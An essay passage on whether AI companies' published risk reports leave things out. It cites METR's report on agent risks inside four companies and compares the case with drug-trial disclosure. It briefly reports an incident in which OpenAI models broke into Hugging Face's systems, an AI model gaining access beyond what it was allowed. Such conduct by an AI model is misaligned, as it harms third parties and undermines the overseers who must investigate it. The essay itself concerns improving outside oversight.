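Comparisons that turn up nothing dramatic also attract less attention. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report. This result is very different from November's, which involved METR and one of the same companies. How much a company redacts may depend as much on the subject of the assessment as on the company's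 general attitude to disclosure, since research methods are worth more to a competitor than many facts about monitoring.

The fuller record may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Investigators working under these limits can find omissions without being able to establish that they have found them all.

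To estimate how often published records leave something out, researchers need either a complete set of fuller records or a random sample of them. Drug approvals come close to providing a complete set, because researchers can start from the trials in the FDA's files and check what was published about each one. They can then calculate a rate, but it applies only to the drugs they studied.

AI has nothing similar yet. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators, and those of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. If evaluators compared every risk report with the internal evidence and published the result each time, they could calculate how often companies left out something material, though only for the companies that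 let them in.
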